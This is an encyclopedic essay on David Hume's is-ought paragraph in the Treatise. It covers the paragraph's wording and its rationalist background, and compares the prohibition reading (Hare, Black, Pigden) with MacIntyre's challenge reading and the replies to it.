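# Hume's is-ought paragraph in the Treatise and its rival readings

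## The paragraph and the argument it closes

The is-ought paragraph is a passage of a little over two hundred words in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, by the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776). It was his first book. Hume remarks in the passage that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without marking the change or giving a reason for it. Later philosophers took from this the general rule that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, and they still disagree about whether Hume meant it. Some think he forbids the step. Others think he wants someone to take it properly, or that he already regards moral judgements as statements of fact about human feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, few passages in his work have divided interpreters so much.

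Hume published the *Treatise* anonymously in London. Books 1 and 2, on the understanding and the passions, came out in January 1739, and Book 3, "Of Morals", at the end of October 1740. David Fate Norton, an editor of the work, knows of only one review of Book 3, compared with four reviews and five notices of the first two books. The is-ought paragraph ends the opening section of Book 3. Scholars cite it as T 3.1.1.27, for book, part, section and paragraph, or as pages 469–470 of L. A. Selby-Bigge's older edition. The critical edition of Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (2007) prints both sets of numbers.

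### The five sentences

Hume begins the paragraph, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, by modestly offering an observation that "may, perhaps, be found of some importance". In every moral system he has met, he says, the author starts "in the ordinary way of reasoning", and proves that there is a God or describes human affairs. Then "of a sudden" the author stops joining sentences with *is* and *is not*, and every sentence has an *ought* or an *ought not*. Hume calls this change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", which in his day meant of the greatest importance.

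Hume states the difficulty in the fourth sentence. Because the *ought* "expresses some new relation or affirmation", an author has to point it out and explain it, and also give a reason "for what seems altogether inconceivable", how it can be "a deduction from others" that are "entirely different from it". Because authors seldom do this, Hume recommends the precaution "to the readers" in the fifth sentence. He predicts that "this small attention" would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality". It would also show, he thinks, that the difference between vice and virtue does not rest "merely on the relations of objects", and that reason does not perceive it.

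Some of these words had a technical use. In the logic Hume's readers had learned, a simple statement has a subject, a predicate and a copula, the word that joins the two, such as *is* in "snow is white". Hume writes as though *ought* were a second copula. "Proposition" probably needs no such explanation, because Erdenk (2015), in *Hume’s Use of “Propositon” and “Deduction” in Hume’s Law*, counts fifty-one uses of the word in the *Treatise* and finds that Hume never distinguishes a proposition from a sentence.

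"Relation" matters more, and Erdenk considers it the paragraph's crucial term. For Hume, a relation is either a connection by which one idea brings another to mind or a respect in which we compare two things. He lists seven relations of the second kind, only four of which he thinks can be known with certainty: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. This list raises the question of which relation *ought* is supposed to express.

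"Deduction" had a loose sense and a strict one. John Locke, in a passage that Erdenk quotes, speaks of finding by "natural deduction" that a proposition is "true or probable", so a deduction could have a merely probable conclusion. Isaac Watts, in his textbook *Logick*, uses the word more strictly, for an inference whose premises "really contain the conclusion". George Berkeley deduces natural events from general laws but says he does not "demonstrate" them, because we cannot know for certain that those laws will hold. "Demonstration" was the stronger term, for proof from premises both necessary and self-evident. Hume's own usage does little to show which sense of "deduction" he meant. By Erdenk's count, he uses the noun four times in the whole *Treatise*, twice in Book 1 for "evident deductions" from principles already established and twice in the section that the is-ought paragraph ends.

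A short argument illustrates the change that Hume complains of: there is a God; this God made human beings and commands them to help one another; therefore human beings ought to help one another. Both premises are claims about what is the case. The conclusion is about what people ought to do, which neither premise mentions. Most readers will supply the missing premise, that creatures ought to obey their maker, without noticing, and that premise also contains an *ought*.

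Samuel Clarke, an English theologian of the generation before Hume, argued in something like this way. According to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Clarke held that God's will always chooses what agrees with "Justice, Equity, Goodness and Truth". Whatever makes such conduct fitting for God makes it fitting for rational creatures too. So all rational creatures "Ought, that is, are obliged" to govern their wills by the same rule. Clarke's argument is a less clear example than the invented one, since "Goodness" is already a moral word, and he could have replied that his premises were never bare statements of fact.

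### Reason or sentiment

Clarke, a moral rationalist, held that reason alone discovers right and wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* names Ralph Cudworth and John Balguy alongside him. Clarke compared our assent to plain moral cases with our assent to the truths of geometry. Locke had less in common with the others, but he conjectured that someone could demonstrate morality as mathematicians demonstrate theorems, and he gave an example: "Where there is no property there is no injustice." Injustice is the violation of a right to something, and property implies such a right, so Locke considered the proposition as certain as anything in Euclid. In William Wollaston's version, a person who acts as if something were so thereby declares that it is so, and no act is right if it declares a falsehood. For example, a poor man who spends like a rich one is "living a lye".

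The opposing sentimentalists, chiefly the Earl of Shaftesbury and Francis Hutcheson, held that moral distinctions depend on feelings of approval and disapproval. Hume agreed. He thought reason had a large role in finding out what a person did and what resulted, but that these discoveries could not produce a moral judgment without feeling. He is less generous to his opponents in the *Treatise* than in his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he concedes that both sides have "specious arguments", meaning plausible ones.

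Hume opens the section with a division from Book 1. Whatever is present to the mind is either an impression, such as a sensation or a feeling, or an idea, which is a fainter copy of an impression. He then asks whether we tell virtue from vice by our impressions or by our ideas. The rationalists have to answer that we do it by comparing ideas, and Hume has two main arguments against them.

The first argument is about motives. People do things because they think them right and hold back because they think them wrong, so morality moves us. Hume claims to have shown in Book 2 that reason alone moves nobody. Since "an active principle can never be founded on an inactive", he concludes that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. To support his claim about reason, he adds that it deals with truth and falsehood. Passions, volitions and actions are "original facts and realities" that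 represent nothing beyond themselves, so they cannot be true or false, or agree or disagree with reason. A mistaken belief may still lead a man astray. He may wrongly think a distant fruit delicious, or choose the wrong way of getting it, but nobody thinks worse of his character for either error.

This argument is harder to defend than Hume supposed. It seems to need the premise that a moral judgement moves us without the help of a further passion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he gives no support for that. He also says in Book 1 that beliefs about future pleasure and pain influence the passions. Millican argues in *Hume* that Hume never held that beliefs cannot cause actions, and that when he later rewrote Books 2 and 3 he left out the argument about passions being neither true nor false, probably with good reason.

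Hume answers Wollaston in a long and rather mocking footnote. If wrongness lay in causing false beliefs, he says, an affair with his neighbour's wife would have been innocent as long as he shut the windows. This objection applies to a cruder theory than Wollaston's, since Wollaston thinks an act can deny a truth even when nobody is watching. The last objection in the note is better. Even if every wrong act is a kind of falsehood, Wollaston still has to explain why falsehood is wrong, which leaves him where he started. Mattey thinks this objection anticipates the is-ought paragraph, and it is hard to disagree, since Hume is complaining about a moral verdict given without an explanation.

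### The search for vice

Hume's second argument leads directly to the paragraph. He says the understanding can only compare ideas (demonstrative reasoning) or infer matters of fact from experience (probable reasoning). So if reason finds vice, vice must be either a relation or a matter of fact.

Hume first argues that vice does not consist in relations. The four relations that allow of certainty hold between stones and trees as well as between people, so if vice consisted in them, a tree could be vicious. Hume imagines an oak or elm that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and destroys the parent tree. The parent caused the sapling to exist and the sapling caused the parent's destruction, just as when a child murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Since the same relations come with guilt in one case and without it in the other, discovering the relations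 is not discovering the guilt. To the objection that the sapling has no will, Hume answers that the will is only the cause of the murder, as the laws of matter are the cause of what the sapling does, so the causes differ but the relations are the same.

He then takes a closer case, incest, which is criminal in human beings although "the very same action" in animals is not. The rationalist might reply that animals lack the reason to see what is wrong with it. Hume calls this arguing in a circle, because "before reason can perceive this turpitude, the turpitude must exist". On the rationalist's own theory, then, the animals' act would also be wrong, even though they would fail to notice. Hume thought this argument "entirely decisive".

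The rationalists said that moral relations bind every rational mind, including God's. But a person can know what virtue is and still not "conform the will to it", so Hume also asks them to prove that awareness of these relations must move every well-disposed will. He thinks they cannot, because we learn what causes what only from experience.

Commentators have often found these arguments weak, asking why there should be only four relations and why a relation should not include the will. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, defends them using Hume's theory of thought. In that theory, ideas are something like mental pictures, and to demonstrate is to compare them, much as a geometer compares figures. A relation that cannot enter into such a comparison is useless for proof. The theory also strengthens the point about incest. A circle of that kind is not a problem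 in general, since a club can admit only people who know its rules even though the rules apply only to members. But if an act is wrong partly because the agent can grasp that it is wrong, then a *picture* of its wrongness would have to contain a picture of itself, and so on without end. Millgram acknowledges a weakness in his defence, which is that hardly any philosopher now accepts the theory of ideas it relies on.

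Hume then turns to the remaining possibility, that vice is a matter of fact that reason can discover. His example is wilful murder. If you "examine it in all lights", he says, you find only "certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts". The vice "entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object", and you find it only when you look into yourself and notice a sentiment of disapproval towards the deed. This sentiment is also a matter of fact, but it is "the object of feeling, not of reason", and it lies in you. Hume concludes that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that, given your nature, you feel blame when you contemplate it.

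A rationalist could insist that he sees the vice in the murder. Millgram finds Hume's answer in Book 1, where Hume looks in the same way for the necessity that ties a cause to its effect. Hume finds only that the cause is next to the effect and comes before it. Since the idea of necessity must still come from somewhere, he traces it to a feeling, the mind's habit of passing from one to the other. The idea of vice also comes from a feeling, because nothing in the murder itself resembles the repugnance that belongs to the idea.

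Hume therefore compares vice and virtue to "sounds, colours, heat and cold", which physicists of his day located in the perceiver rather than in objects. He regards this view of morals as a considerable advance in theory, but one with "little or no influence on practice". Nothing concerns us more than our own pleasure and uneasiness, he argues, and if these favour virtue, we need nothing else to regulate our conduct.

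The is-ought paragraph comes next. In its last clause, Hume returns to this second argument, saying that the distinction between vice and virtue does not rest merely on relations and that reason does not perceive it. So he expected the paragraph to count against the rationalists, whatever else he wanted from it.

### Four questions about the wording

Readers who accept all this still disagree about whether "deduction" in the paragraph means strict proof or any inference. If Hume means strict proof, he may not be objecting to probable arguments from facts to duties. If he means any inference, his claim is much broader, and awkward for him, since he often seems to draw moral conclusions from facts about human nature.

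Hume writes that the step from "is" to "ought" "seems altogether inconceivable", not that it is inconceivable. "Seems" may be understatement, since he has just said that his observation may "perhaps" matter and is about to "presume" to recommend a precaution that he expects to overturn whole systems. But he may also mean the word literally. Or he may be speaking ironically, and think the step looks inconceivable only to people who search for it where the rationalists did.

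Hume never explains how *ought* is "entirely different" from what went before. One paragraph earlier, he called disapprobation a matter of fact. If a moral judgement is a report of that fact, then it also states a fact, and the difference may only be that it is about the person judging rather than the deed. Other readers think Hume had already stopped treating moral judgements as statements.

By "vulgar" systems, Hume meant common or widely held ones; the word then carried no suggestion of coarseness. The paragraph's final clause fits the rationalists best, but Osmola and Załuski, in *“Is” and “Ought” in Hume’s and Kant’s Philosophy*, report two other candidates, the religious morality of the time and even Hutcheson's system, which is presumably among "every system" that Hume had met with. Pigden, in *Snare’s Puzzle/Hume’s Purpose*, discusses a puzzle that the philosopher Frank Snare raised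 about all of them. Snare could not see how a ban on deriving an *ought* from an *is* would harm such systems, since an author could save one by adding an *ought* to the premises.

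## The prohibition reading and Black's name for it

On the prohibition reading, which Snare took for granted, Hume denies that any moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises alone. Philosophers now often call this rule Hume's law. Readers in Hume's day rather neglected the is-ought paragraph, as Pigden notes in *On the Triviality of Hume’s Law*, and debate about it peaked only in the middle of the twentieth century.

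### From a paragraph to a law

A few early readers did take notice. According to Pigden, Jeremy Bentham thought that Hume had expressed a profound truth, and the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it true but not profound. Zhang (2023), in *Jeremy Bentham on David Hume*, says that Bentham sided with Hume over *is* and *ought* but dismissed Hume's moral sense as a fiction of "ipse dixitism" (roughly, treating one's own say-so as a standard). Reid opposed Hume altogether on the foundations of morals, but he could accept the rule because he believed that the first principles of morality are self-evident and so need not be derived from anything else.

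In *Logic and the Basis of Ethics*, the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior (1949) addressed the dispute over whether moral qualities are a kind of natural quality. He thought that two short sections of Hume's *Treatise* and one short chapter by Reid already contained almost everything logic could contribute to it. The is-ought paragraph closes one of those two sections.

Prior did not think Hume discovered the rule, though. He found it in Cudworth, who saw that "We ought to do X" does not follow from "God commands us to do X" unless we add that we ought to do what God commands. Adding instead that God commands us to obey his commands does not help. Shaftesbury made the same complaint about writers who base our duties as citizens on a promise. When they are asked why a man must keep his word, he said, they answer that the man has given his word to keep it. If the rule was already in use, it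 is easier to believe that Hume would rely on it without proving it.

The Oxford philosophers R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), and P. H. Nowell-Smith, soon afterwards, did most to give the paragraph its modern standing. Both cited Hume in support of the ban on deriving an "ought" from an "is". Both were non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express feelings or prescriptions and are not strictly true or false.

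On the prohibition reading, Hume argues that no *ought* follows from statements about what is the case, because such statements contain no *ought* and the conclusion of a valid deduction contains nothing that is not already in its premises.

The second premise is close to Hume's own words about "some new relation or affirmation". The first, the conservativeness of logic, is not in the paragraph, but readers have reasonable grounds for supplying it. Watts's test of a true syllogism was that the premises contain the conclusion, and Colin Drummond, Hume's logic professor at Edinburgh, taught something similar. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, quotes Drummond telling his students that there is "no new matter" in the conclusion of a valid syllogism, only a different arrangement of the terms. Hume's phrase "copulations of propositions" also points towards logic, since he uses "copulation" everywhere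 else to mean sex, as Pigden observes in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*.

Hume argues in a similar way about induction, the inference from past to future. He holds that no premises about what has been can guarantee a conclusion about what will be, since the future is something new. Pigden counts this in favour of the prohibition reading. The parallel is imperfect, though, because Hume denied that such inferences were demonstrations but never told anyone to stop making them, and he went on making them himself.

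Hare gave the ban a different foundation. He thought that a moral judgement typically includes an imperative, so that anyone who accepts that he ought to pay a debt accepts the instruction "Pay it". His rule was that an imperative conclusion needs at least one imperative premise. "Turn it off" does not follow from "The kettle is boiling", but it does if we add "Turn the kettle off whenever it boils". If every *ought* carries an imperative, and no statement of fact does, then Hume's law follows. Hare described his rule as the basis of Hume's observation. He justified the rule by the principle that a conclusion contains nothing that is not already in the premises, which he credited to "Wittgenstein and others". The attribution amuses Pigden, since the principle was a commonplace in the eighteenth century.

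Hare insisted that one command can follow from others, but he never explained exactly what "following" means when nothing is true or false. Pigden explains it using an idea from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. A command follows from a set of commands, in given circumstances, if nobody could obey the set without obeying that command too. Pigden adds the condition that someone could obey the whole set, because otherwise any command would follow from a set that is impossible to obey, or from no commands. Given this condition, no command follows from premises that are all statements of fact, because they give us nothing to obey. Hare's rule then no longer depends on the metaphor of premises "containing" a conclusion.

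The rule about imperatives is defensible, but it may not have been Hume's. He doesn't mention commands that we give in the paragraph, and in the one before it he compares vice and virtue to heat and cold, which we report rather than command. Hare's foundation explains why a prescriptivist, his kind of non-cognitivist, would want Hume's law.

It is not clear who first wrote "Hume's law". One unconfirmed attribution is to Hare in 1954. First Things' *Ought and Is* could not trace the phrase and guessed that it was more recent than "Hume's guillotine", which cannot be right if Hare was using it in 1954. The origin of "Hume's guillotine" is clearer.

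### Black's guillotine

Max Black published *The Gap Between "Is" and "Should"* in *The Philosophical Review* in 1964. The previous issue had printed John Searle's better-known attempt to derive a duty from the fact that someone has made a promise, but Black had written his paper independently. *Artykuły o treści etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»* (Jedynak 1967), a Polish survey of the journal's articles on ethics, sets out Black's argument.

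Black begins with how Hare, Nowell-Smith and others had used the is-ought paragraph. He coins the name "Hume's guillotine" for the ban on passing from *is* to *ought*, presumably because it cuts the two apart. But he does not commit himself to the view that Hume issued the ban, remarking that we do not know for certain whether Hume was condemning a logical mistake or only expressing a doubt.

Black then divides statements by their wording. A factual statement has the copula "is" or "is not" and no word such as "should", "must" or "may". He treats the rest as "should" statements. He understands the guillotine as the claim that "only statements of fact can follow from statements of fact", which he thinks is false.

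Black suggests two reasons why so many people believe the prohibition. One is the idea that a term can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it appears in a premise. Black says this is true of syllogisms but not of all reasoning. For example, "A citizen is a person" implies that a married citizen is a married person, though the premise doesn't mention marriage. The other reason is the belief that "should" statements and imperatives cannot even serve as premises. Black rejects this too, because we often reason with them.

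His counterexample comes from chess, with Bobby Fischer playing the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik:

1. Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik.
2. The one and only way to checkmate Botvinnik is to move the queen.
3. Therefore Fischer should move the queen.

The first line states what Fischer wants, and the second states a fact about the position on the board. The third contains a "should", and Black denies that it is really a factual statement, since it also encourages Fischer to make the move. He thinks the premises give a good and convincing reason for the conclusion. Anyone who accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion would presumably be joking or using the words in some other way.

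Black accepts that a gap remains between theory and practice, which only the person concerned can cross, by committing himself to a course of action. Someone advising Fischer could state the two premises and stop without being irrational, since to say that he should move the queen is to give advice, and it is not irrational to keep advice to oneself. But Black considers the argument sound and sees no point in inventing a special "practical" logic for it.

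M. F. Cohen replied in the same journal in 1965 that if a "should" statement is meant to encourage or permit, it is neither true nor false. Since a valid argument leads from true premises to a true conclusion, he argued, a "should" statement cannot be the conclusion of one. Cohen has found a real tension in Black's account, but his objection goes further than a defender of Hume's law would want. By the same standard, "Fischer should move the queen" would not follow from "Fischer should do whatever wins" either, and Hare had worked hard to show that such inferences are valid.

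A simpler difficulty is that the "should" in the chess example is not a moral one. It means only that moving the queen will get Fischer what he wants. In the same sense, a poisoner who wants to kill quickly should use a larger dose. Hume did not object to this kind of reasoning about means, as his example of the distant fruit shows.

In *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis* (1978), the Australian philosopher David Stove made a related complaint about how Black had stated the thesis. Stove takes Hume to mean that no ethical statement can be deduced from a factual one. Black attributes to Hume the broader claim that no non-factual statement of any kind can be deduced from a factual one, which Stove calls "obviously false". From "It is raining" we can deduce "It is raining or it is not raining". This conclusion is true whatever the weather, so Stove does not count it as factual, and every factual statement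 has a consequence like it. The example does not affect Stove's version, which concerns only ethical statements.

The example about rain is less damaging to Black than Stove thought. Black sorted statements by the words in them, so a sentence with "is" and without "should" counts as factual, however empty it is. But Stove is right about the scope of the ban. Black could point out that Hume singles out the word *ought*, which has many uses outside morality, but Hume's complaint is about "every system of morality" and the distinction between vice and virtue. If the ban covers only moral conclusions, the chess argument does not violate it.

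### What logic alone forbids

Pigden thinks Hume does forbid the step from *is* to *ought*, but only as a point of formal logic. He illustrates this with the inference "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife." Anyone who knows what "bachelor" means will accept it, but its form does not make it valid. "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same form, but its premise is true and its conclusion is false. To make the first inference formally valid, we have to add the premise that no bachelor has a wife. This is a bridge principle, a statement that links the terms of the premise to those of the conclusion, and here it is true by definition.

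Hume might therefore be denying either of two things. He might mean that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises by logic alone, just as "Fritz has no wife" does not follow by logic alone from "Fritz is a bachelor". Or he might also mean that no definition can supply the missing premise, in the way that the definition of "bachelor" supplies "No bachelor has a wife". The second claim is much stronger, because a successful definition of "duty" in terms of, say, human happiness would refute it but not the first. Pigden attributes only the first to Hume. He adds that Drummond's lectures had made the distinction available, because Drummond said that a syllogism's conclusion follows "formally" and not "materially".

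The best evidence for Pigden is that Hume offers such definitions himself. In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he defines virtue as whatever quality of mind gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". Later in Book 3 of the *Treatise*, he says that we call ourselves obliged to do something when the neglect of it displeases us in a certain way. If courage gives spectators this pleasing sentiment, that fact about human beings, together with the definition of virtue, entails that courage is a virtue. If Hume had meant in the is-ought paragraph that no definition could link "is" to "ought", he would have contradicted himself.

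This assumes that Hume was giving the meaning of a word. But in the *Enquiry* he calls his account of virtue a "hypothesis", which is an odd name for a definition. Prior had also warned that moral premises tend to enter arguments disguised as definitions. If a theologian says that "our Maker" means someone we ought to obey, he then has to show that God is our Maker in that sense, which requires the moral premise he hoped to avoid. Pigden himself doubts that Hume's definitions are correct and claims only that Hume believed them.

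The narrow reading also answers Snare's puzzle about authors who save a system by adding an *ought*. Pigden thinks Hume aimed to show that morality cannot be demonstrated. A demonstration has to start from self-evident truths. If an author starts with a moral premise, he must show that it is self-evident, and Hume believed his arguments about relations had just ruled this out. If he starts with other truths, Hume's law stops him from reaching a moral conclusion. Adding an *ought* therefore gets the author past Hume's law but leaves him with a moral premise that he must show to be self-evident.

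Locke, among others, was open to this attack, because he thought that a demonstration of morality could start from the ideas of God and of ourselves as rational beings. In 1692 his friend William Molyneux urged him to write a treatise setting it out. Locke replied that whether he was able to do it was "another question", but he kept the claim in later editions of his *Essay*.

Pigden's reading may also explain why the is-ought paragraph has no counterpart in the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. By then Hume had argued, in his other *Enquiry*, that demonstration yields nothing of substance outside quantity and number, and had dismissed Locke's example about property and injustice as no more than an imperfect definition. If self-evident truths outside mathematics are all this trivial, whatever follows from them is trivial too, and Hume no longer needed a separate argument about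 *ought*. This is a guess, but it fits the dates.

Pigden's account of the paragraph's purpose fits its wording less well. Hume complains of authors who begin with "observations concerning human affairs", which are not self-evident, so nobody could have built a demonstration on them, with or without an *ought*. At the end of the paragraph, Hume says that reason does not perceive the distinction between vice and virtue. Pigden has to insert "demonstrative" before "reason" to make the clause match the aim he describes, but Hume had spent the preceding pages arguing against probable reasoning as well.

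The ban also must be qualified to be true. In 1960 Prior, who had once defended it, produced counterexamples. In the best known, the premise is that tea-drinking is common in England, and the conclusion is that either this is true or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The inference is valid, because a true statement remains true when we add "or" and any other statement. The conclusion therefore contains an *ought* that does not appear in the premise.

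Pigden answers that the *ought* contributes nothing to the validity of the inference, which would stay valid if the conclusion ended with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" or "all New Zealanders ought not to be shot". He calls an expression vacuous in an argument if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. The repaired principle is that a non-logical expression can appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it also appears in the premises. The same reasoning answers Black's example of the married citizen, since a hungry citizen is also a hungry person.

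Pigden can prove this principle for standard logic, and Hume's law, that no non-vacuous *ought* follows from an *is*, is a special case of it. The proof assumes that "ought" is an ordinary word and not a logical one like "or" or "not". The philosopher Gerhard Schurz rejects that assumption, but he has proved a version of the law that doesn't need it. Hume could not have known either proof, and Pigden can claim at most that Hume's slogan was nearly right.

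The repaired law shows little about morality in particular. We cannot derive a non-vacuous conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that do not mention hedgehogs, and nobody infers from this that statements about hedgehogs express feelings. Yet Hare and other non-cognitivists seem to have reasoned this way about *ought*. Non-cognitivism, together with the conservativeness of logic, would explain why no *ought* follows from an *is*, so they took the ban as evidence for non-cognitivism, even though conservativeness alone explains the ban.

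Pigden goes further and argues that Prior's example refutes Hare. If "ought to be shot" contained a command, he says, the conclusion about tea would amount to "If tea-drinking is not common in England, shoot all New Zealanders", and by Hare's own rule no command follows from a fact about tea. Since Prior's inference is valid, the *ought* cannot contain a command. Hare might reply that a moral judgement loses its imperative force when it is only one part of an "either ... or" statement. That would answer the example, but he would have to accept that an *ought* sometimes follows from an *is*.

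## MacIntyre's 1959 challenge and the replies

Whether or not Hume's law is true, Hume himself often seems to break it. In 1959 the Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre based a new reading of the is-ought paragraph on this fact in "Hume on 'Is' and 'Ought'", a paper in *The Philosophical Review*. He had attacked emotivism, the kind of non-cognitivism that treats moral judgements as expressions of feeling, in his master's thesis, so he was unlikely to let Hare's and Nowell-Smith's reading of Hume go unchallenged. Until then, as Hsueh Qu writes in *Laying Down Hume’s Law*, the prohibition reading had been the standard one and arguably the only one.

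MacIntyre proposed the challenge reading, on which Hume both raises and resolves a difficulty about the step from "is" to "ought". Portela concludes in *Hume e o is-ought problem* that Hume did not deny that we have moral duties, but wanted writers to make the step properly.

### Common interest and the duties of justice

MacIntyre's main evidence is the account of justice that begins a few pages after the is-ought paragraph. Hume argues there that people respect one another's property because generosity is limited and goods are scarce and easy to carry off, so everyone does better if they all leave each other's possessions alone. When people notice this, they settle into a convention, which Hume calls "a general sense of common interest", and the rules of property grow out of it. Hume starts from facts about what people are like and what benefits them, and ends with duties. MacIntyre says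 that if Hume had meant to forbid this step, he would have been the first to violate his own rule.

*ヒュームの‘Is-Ought' Passageについて*, a Japanese paper on the paragraph, identifies two remarks in Book 3 that raise the same problem. In one, Hume says that self-interest first leads people to establish justice, and that we morally approve of it because of sympathy with the public interest. In the other, he asks why a character is virtuous or vicious and answers that the sight of it causes a particular kind of pleasure or uneasiness.

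MacIntyre argues that notions such as wanting, needing and pleasure let us infer duties from facts, because they describe human beings and also bear on what we should do. Botwinick, in *Hume on Is-Ought*, explains how this works for justice. We may infer that people ought to follow a course of action from the premise that they generally agree it furthers the public interest. A critic will want to add the premise that whatever is in everyone's long-term interest ought to be done, but MacIntyre considers this redundant, because agreement about common interest is part of what "ought" means.

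That claim about meaning is hard to find in Hume. He asks how the rules of justice originated, and then asks separately why we "annex the idea of virtue to justice". If "ought" already meant something about common interest, the second question would need no answer. Hume thinks it does need one, and he appeals to sympathy to answer it. This correction doesn't save the prohibition reading, though, since it is also a fact about human beings that they sympathise with one another.

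Pigden accepts that Hume tries to get from facts to duties, and thinks that parts of the *Treatise* can be read as attempts to do it in two stages. If Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, it follows that Anand ought to get out of check, but only according to the rules of chess. Similarly, a man who has promised to pay a debt ought to pay it according to the rules of promising. The second stage, from these rules to a moral duty, needs a definition that links the rules to morality, and Pigden thinks Hume believed he had one. Pigden reads Hume as denying only that logic alone can take us from facts to duties, so Hume can use a definition to make the step without contradicting himself.

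The first replies to MacIntyre, by R. F. Atkinson and M. J. Scott-Taggart, appeared together in *The Philosophical Review* in 1961. Atkinson still held that Hume rules out any deduction of an *ought* from an *is*. Hume's practice alone cannot refute this reading, since a philosopher may break his own rule. But Hume would have had to break it within a few pages of stating it, and repeatedly after that, so most defenders of the prohibition reading have preferred to argue that he kept it.

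### Explaining a judgement and making one

Murray Macbeth, in a 1992 paper subtitled "MacIntyre's Mistake", replies that Hume's apparent inferences explain where our moral judgements come from and what goes on in our minds when we make them. On this reading, Hume was not drawing moral conclusions at all. An explanation of why people think stealing is wrong can consist entirely of facts, and its conclusion is a fact too.

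Botwinick gives an example of such an explanation, though he uses it to support his own reading. Mr Jones has paid for a man's education and now asks the man to tutor Jones's grandchild. Suppose it is a law of human nature that anyone who considers such an act of gratitude impartially will approve of it. Given that the man knows what Jones has done for him, it follows that an impartial observer will judge that he ought to help. The *ought* appears in the conclusion only as part of what the observer judges.

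Botwinick recognises that this does not show whether the observer is right. He replies that for Hume a moral judgement is correct simply because sympathy produced it. That may be Hume's view, but it does more than explain the judgement, and a defender of Hume's law could fairly ask whether it is a moral premise.

Macbeth's answer fits much of Book 3, including the question of why we annex the idea of virtue to justice, because that question is about how people come to judge as they do. It works less well where Hume tells people that they judge badly. Nicholas Capaldi and A. R. Konrad went further and held that Hume rejected even the possibility of a prescriptive ethics. Qu finds this hard to reconcile with the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, in which Hume hopes that his work "may contribute to the amendment of men's lives". Hume had already attempted such amendment earlier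 in the same section of the *Enquiry*.

### The monkish virtues

By the "monkish virtues" Hume means celibacy, fasting, penance, self-denial, humility and similar habits. He complains that they serve no purpose and "stupify the understanding and harden the heart", and concludes that we "justly" transfer them to the list of vices. Transferring them implies that they were not already on that list. Hume must have known that many of his readers counted humility, at least, as a virtue, so he was correcting their opinion and not just describing it.

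As it stands, his argument is a step from "is" to "ought":

1. The monkish virtues are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others.
2. Therefore, the monkish virtues are vices.

W. D. Hudson replied to MacIntyre in 1964 that Hume's inferences contain a moral premise he does not state, and Qu has revived this reply, which he says few scholars took up. With the premise restored, the argument becomes:

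1. The monkish virtues are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others.
2. Whatever qualities are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others are vices.
3. Therefore, the monkish virtues are vices.

Hume's law permits this argument because one of the premises is already moral. Qu thinks Hume very nearly states that premise. The section opens with the claim that personal merit consists entirely in qualities "useful or agreeable to the person himself or to others". Just before he turns to the monkish virtues, Hume adds that people who judge without superstition will never count any other quality as merit. Strictly, this shows only that fasting is not a virtue, so Qu has to extend the principle to conclude that it is a vice. The extension is natural, and Hume needs something like it for his own conclusion.

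Qu counts the added premise as moral because it moves anyone who accepts it to try not to develop harmful traits and to dislike them in others. By the same test, a sociopath who says "murder is wrong" in the same tone as "the floor is creaky" has not made a moral judgement.

MacIntyre had considered and rejected this kind of reply. He wrote that such a premise is "at best a kind of compressed definition", rather than a moral principle. He seems to have meant that a definition can be left out of an argument. If "vice" simply means a harmful and disagreeable quality, the conclusion would rest on fact alone. Anyone who knows the word could go straight from the first premise to the conclusion, just as we go from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife".

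In his 1961 reply, Scott-Taggart argued that the criteria for applying a word correctly are not the same as its definition. We may call a liquid an acid because it turns litmus paper red, for example, but "acid" does not mean "liquid that turns litmus red". Hudson similarly argued that although we may be applying rules that most people accept when we make a moral judgement, it doesn't follow that the judgement is equivalent to a statement about those rules. A referee who calls a foul, for instance, applies the rulebook without describing it. Both arguments show that MacIntyre's conclusion doesn't follow from the way Hume uses words like "vice", though they don't rule out that Hume had a definition in mind.

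For that, Qu turns to Hume's description of his method. Hume says in the *Enquiry* that he will gather the qualities people praise and those they blame, and observe what each group has in common. He calls this "a question of fact, not of abstract science", which he can settle only by "the experimental method". Near the end of the book he also confesses to some "diffidence and scepticism" about his result, since people have argued about the subject for so long. If the result were true by definition, Hume would have needed no experiments to establish it and would have had no reason for diffidence.

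This is a good answer to MacIntyre's version, in which the word itself contains the reference to common interest. But Qu concedes in a footnote that another principle has a better claim to be true by definition, namely that the qualities we approve of are virtues. If the same goes for disapproval and vice, an opponent can split the added premise in two:

1. The monkish virtues are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others.
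2. People who judge without prejudice disapprove of qualities like that.
3. A vice is a quality that people who judge without prejudice disapprove of.
4. Therefore, the monkish virtues are vices.

Hume could have learned the second premise by observation, and the third resembles the definition of vice that he gives in an appendix to the *Enquiry*. So he could have followed the experimental method without needing a moral premise.

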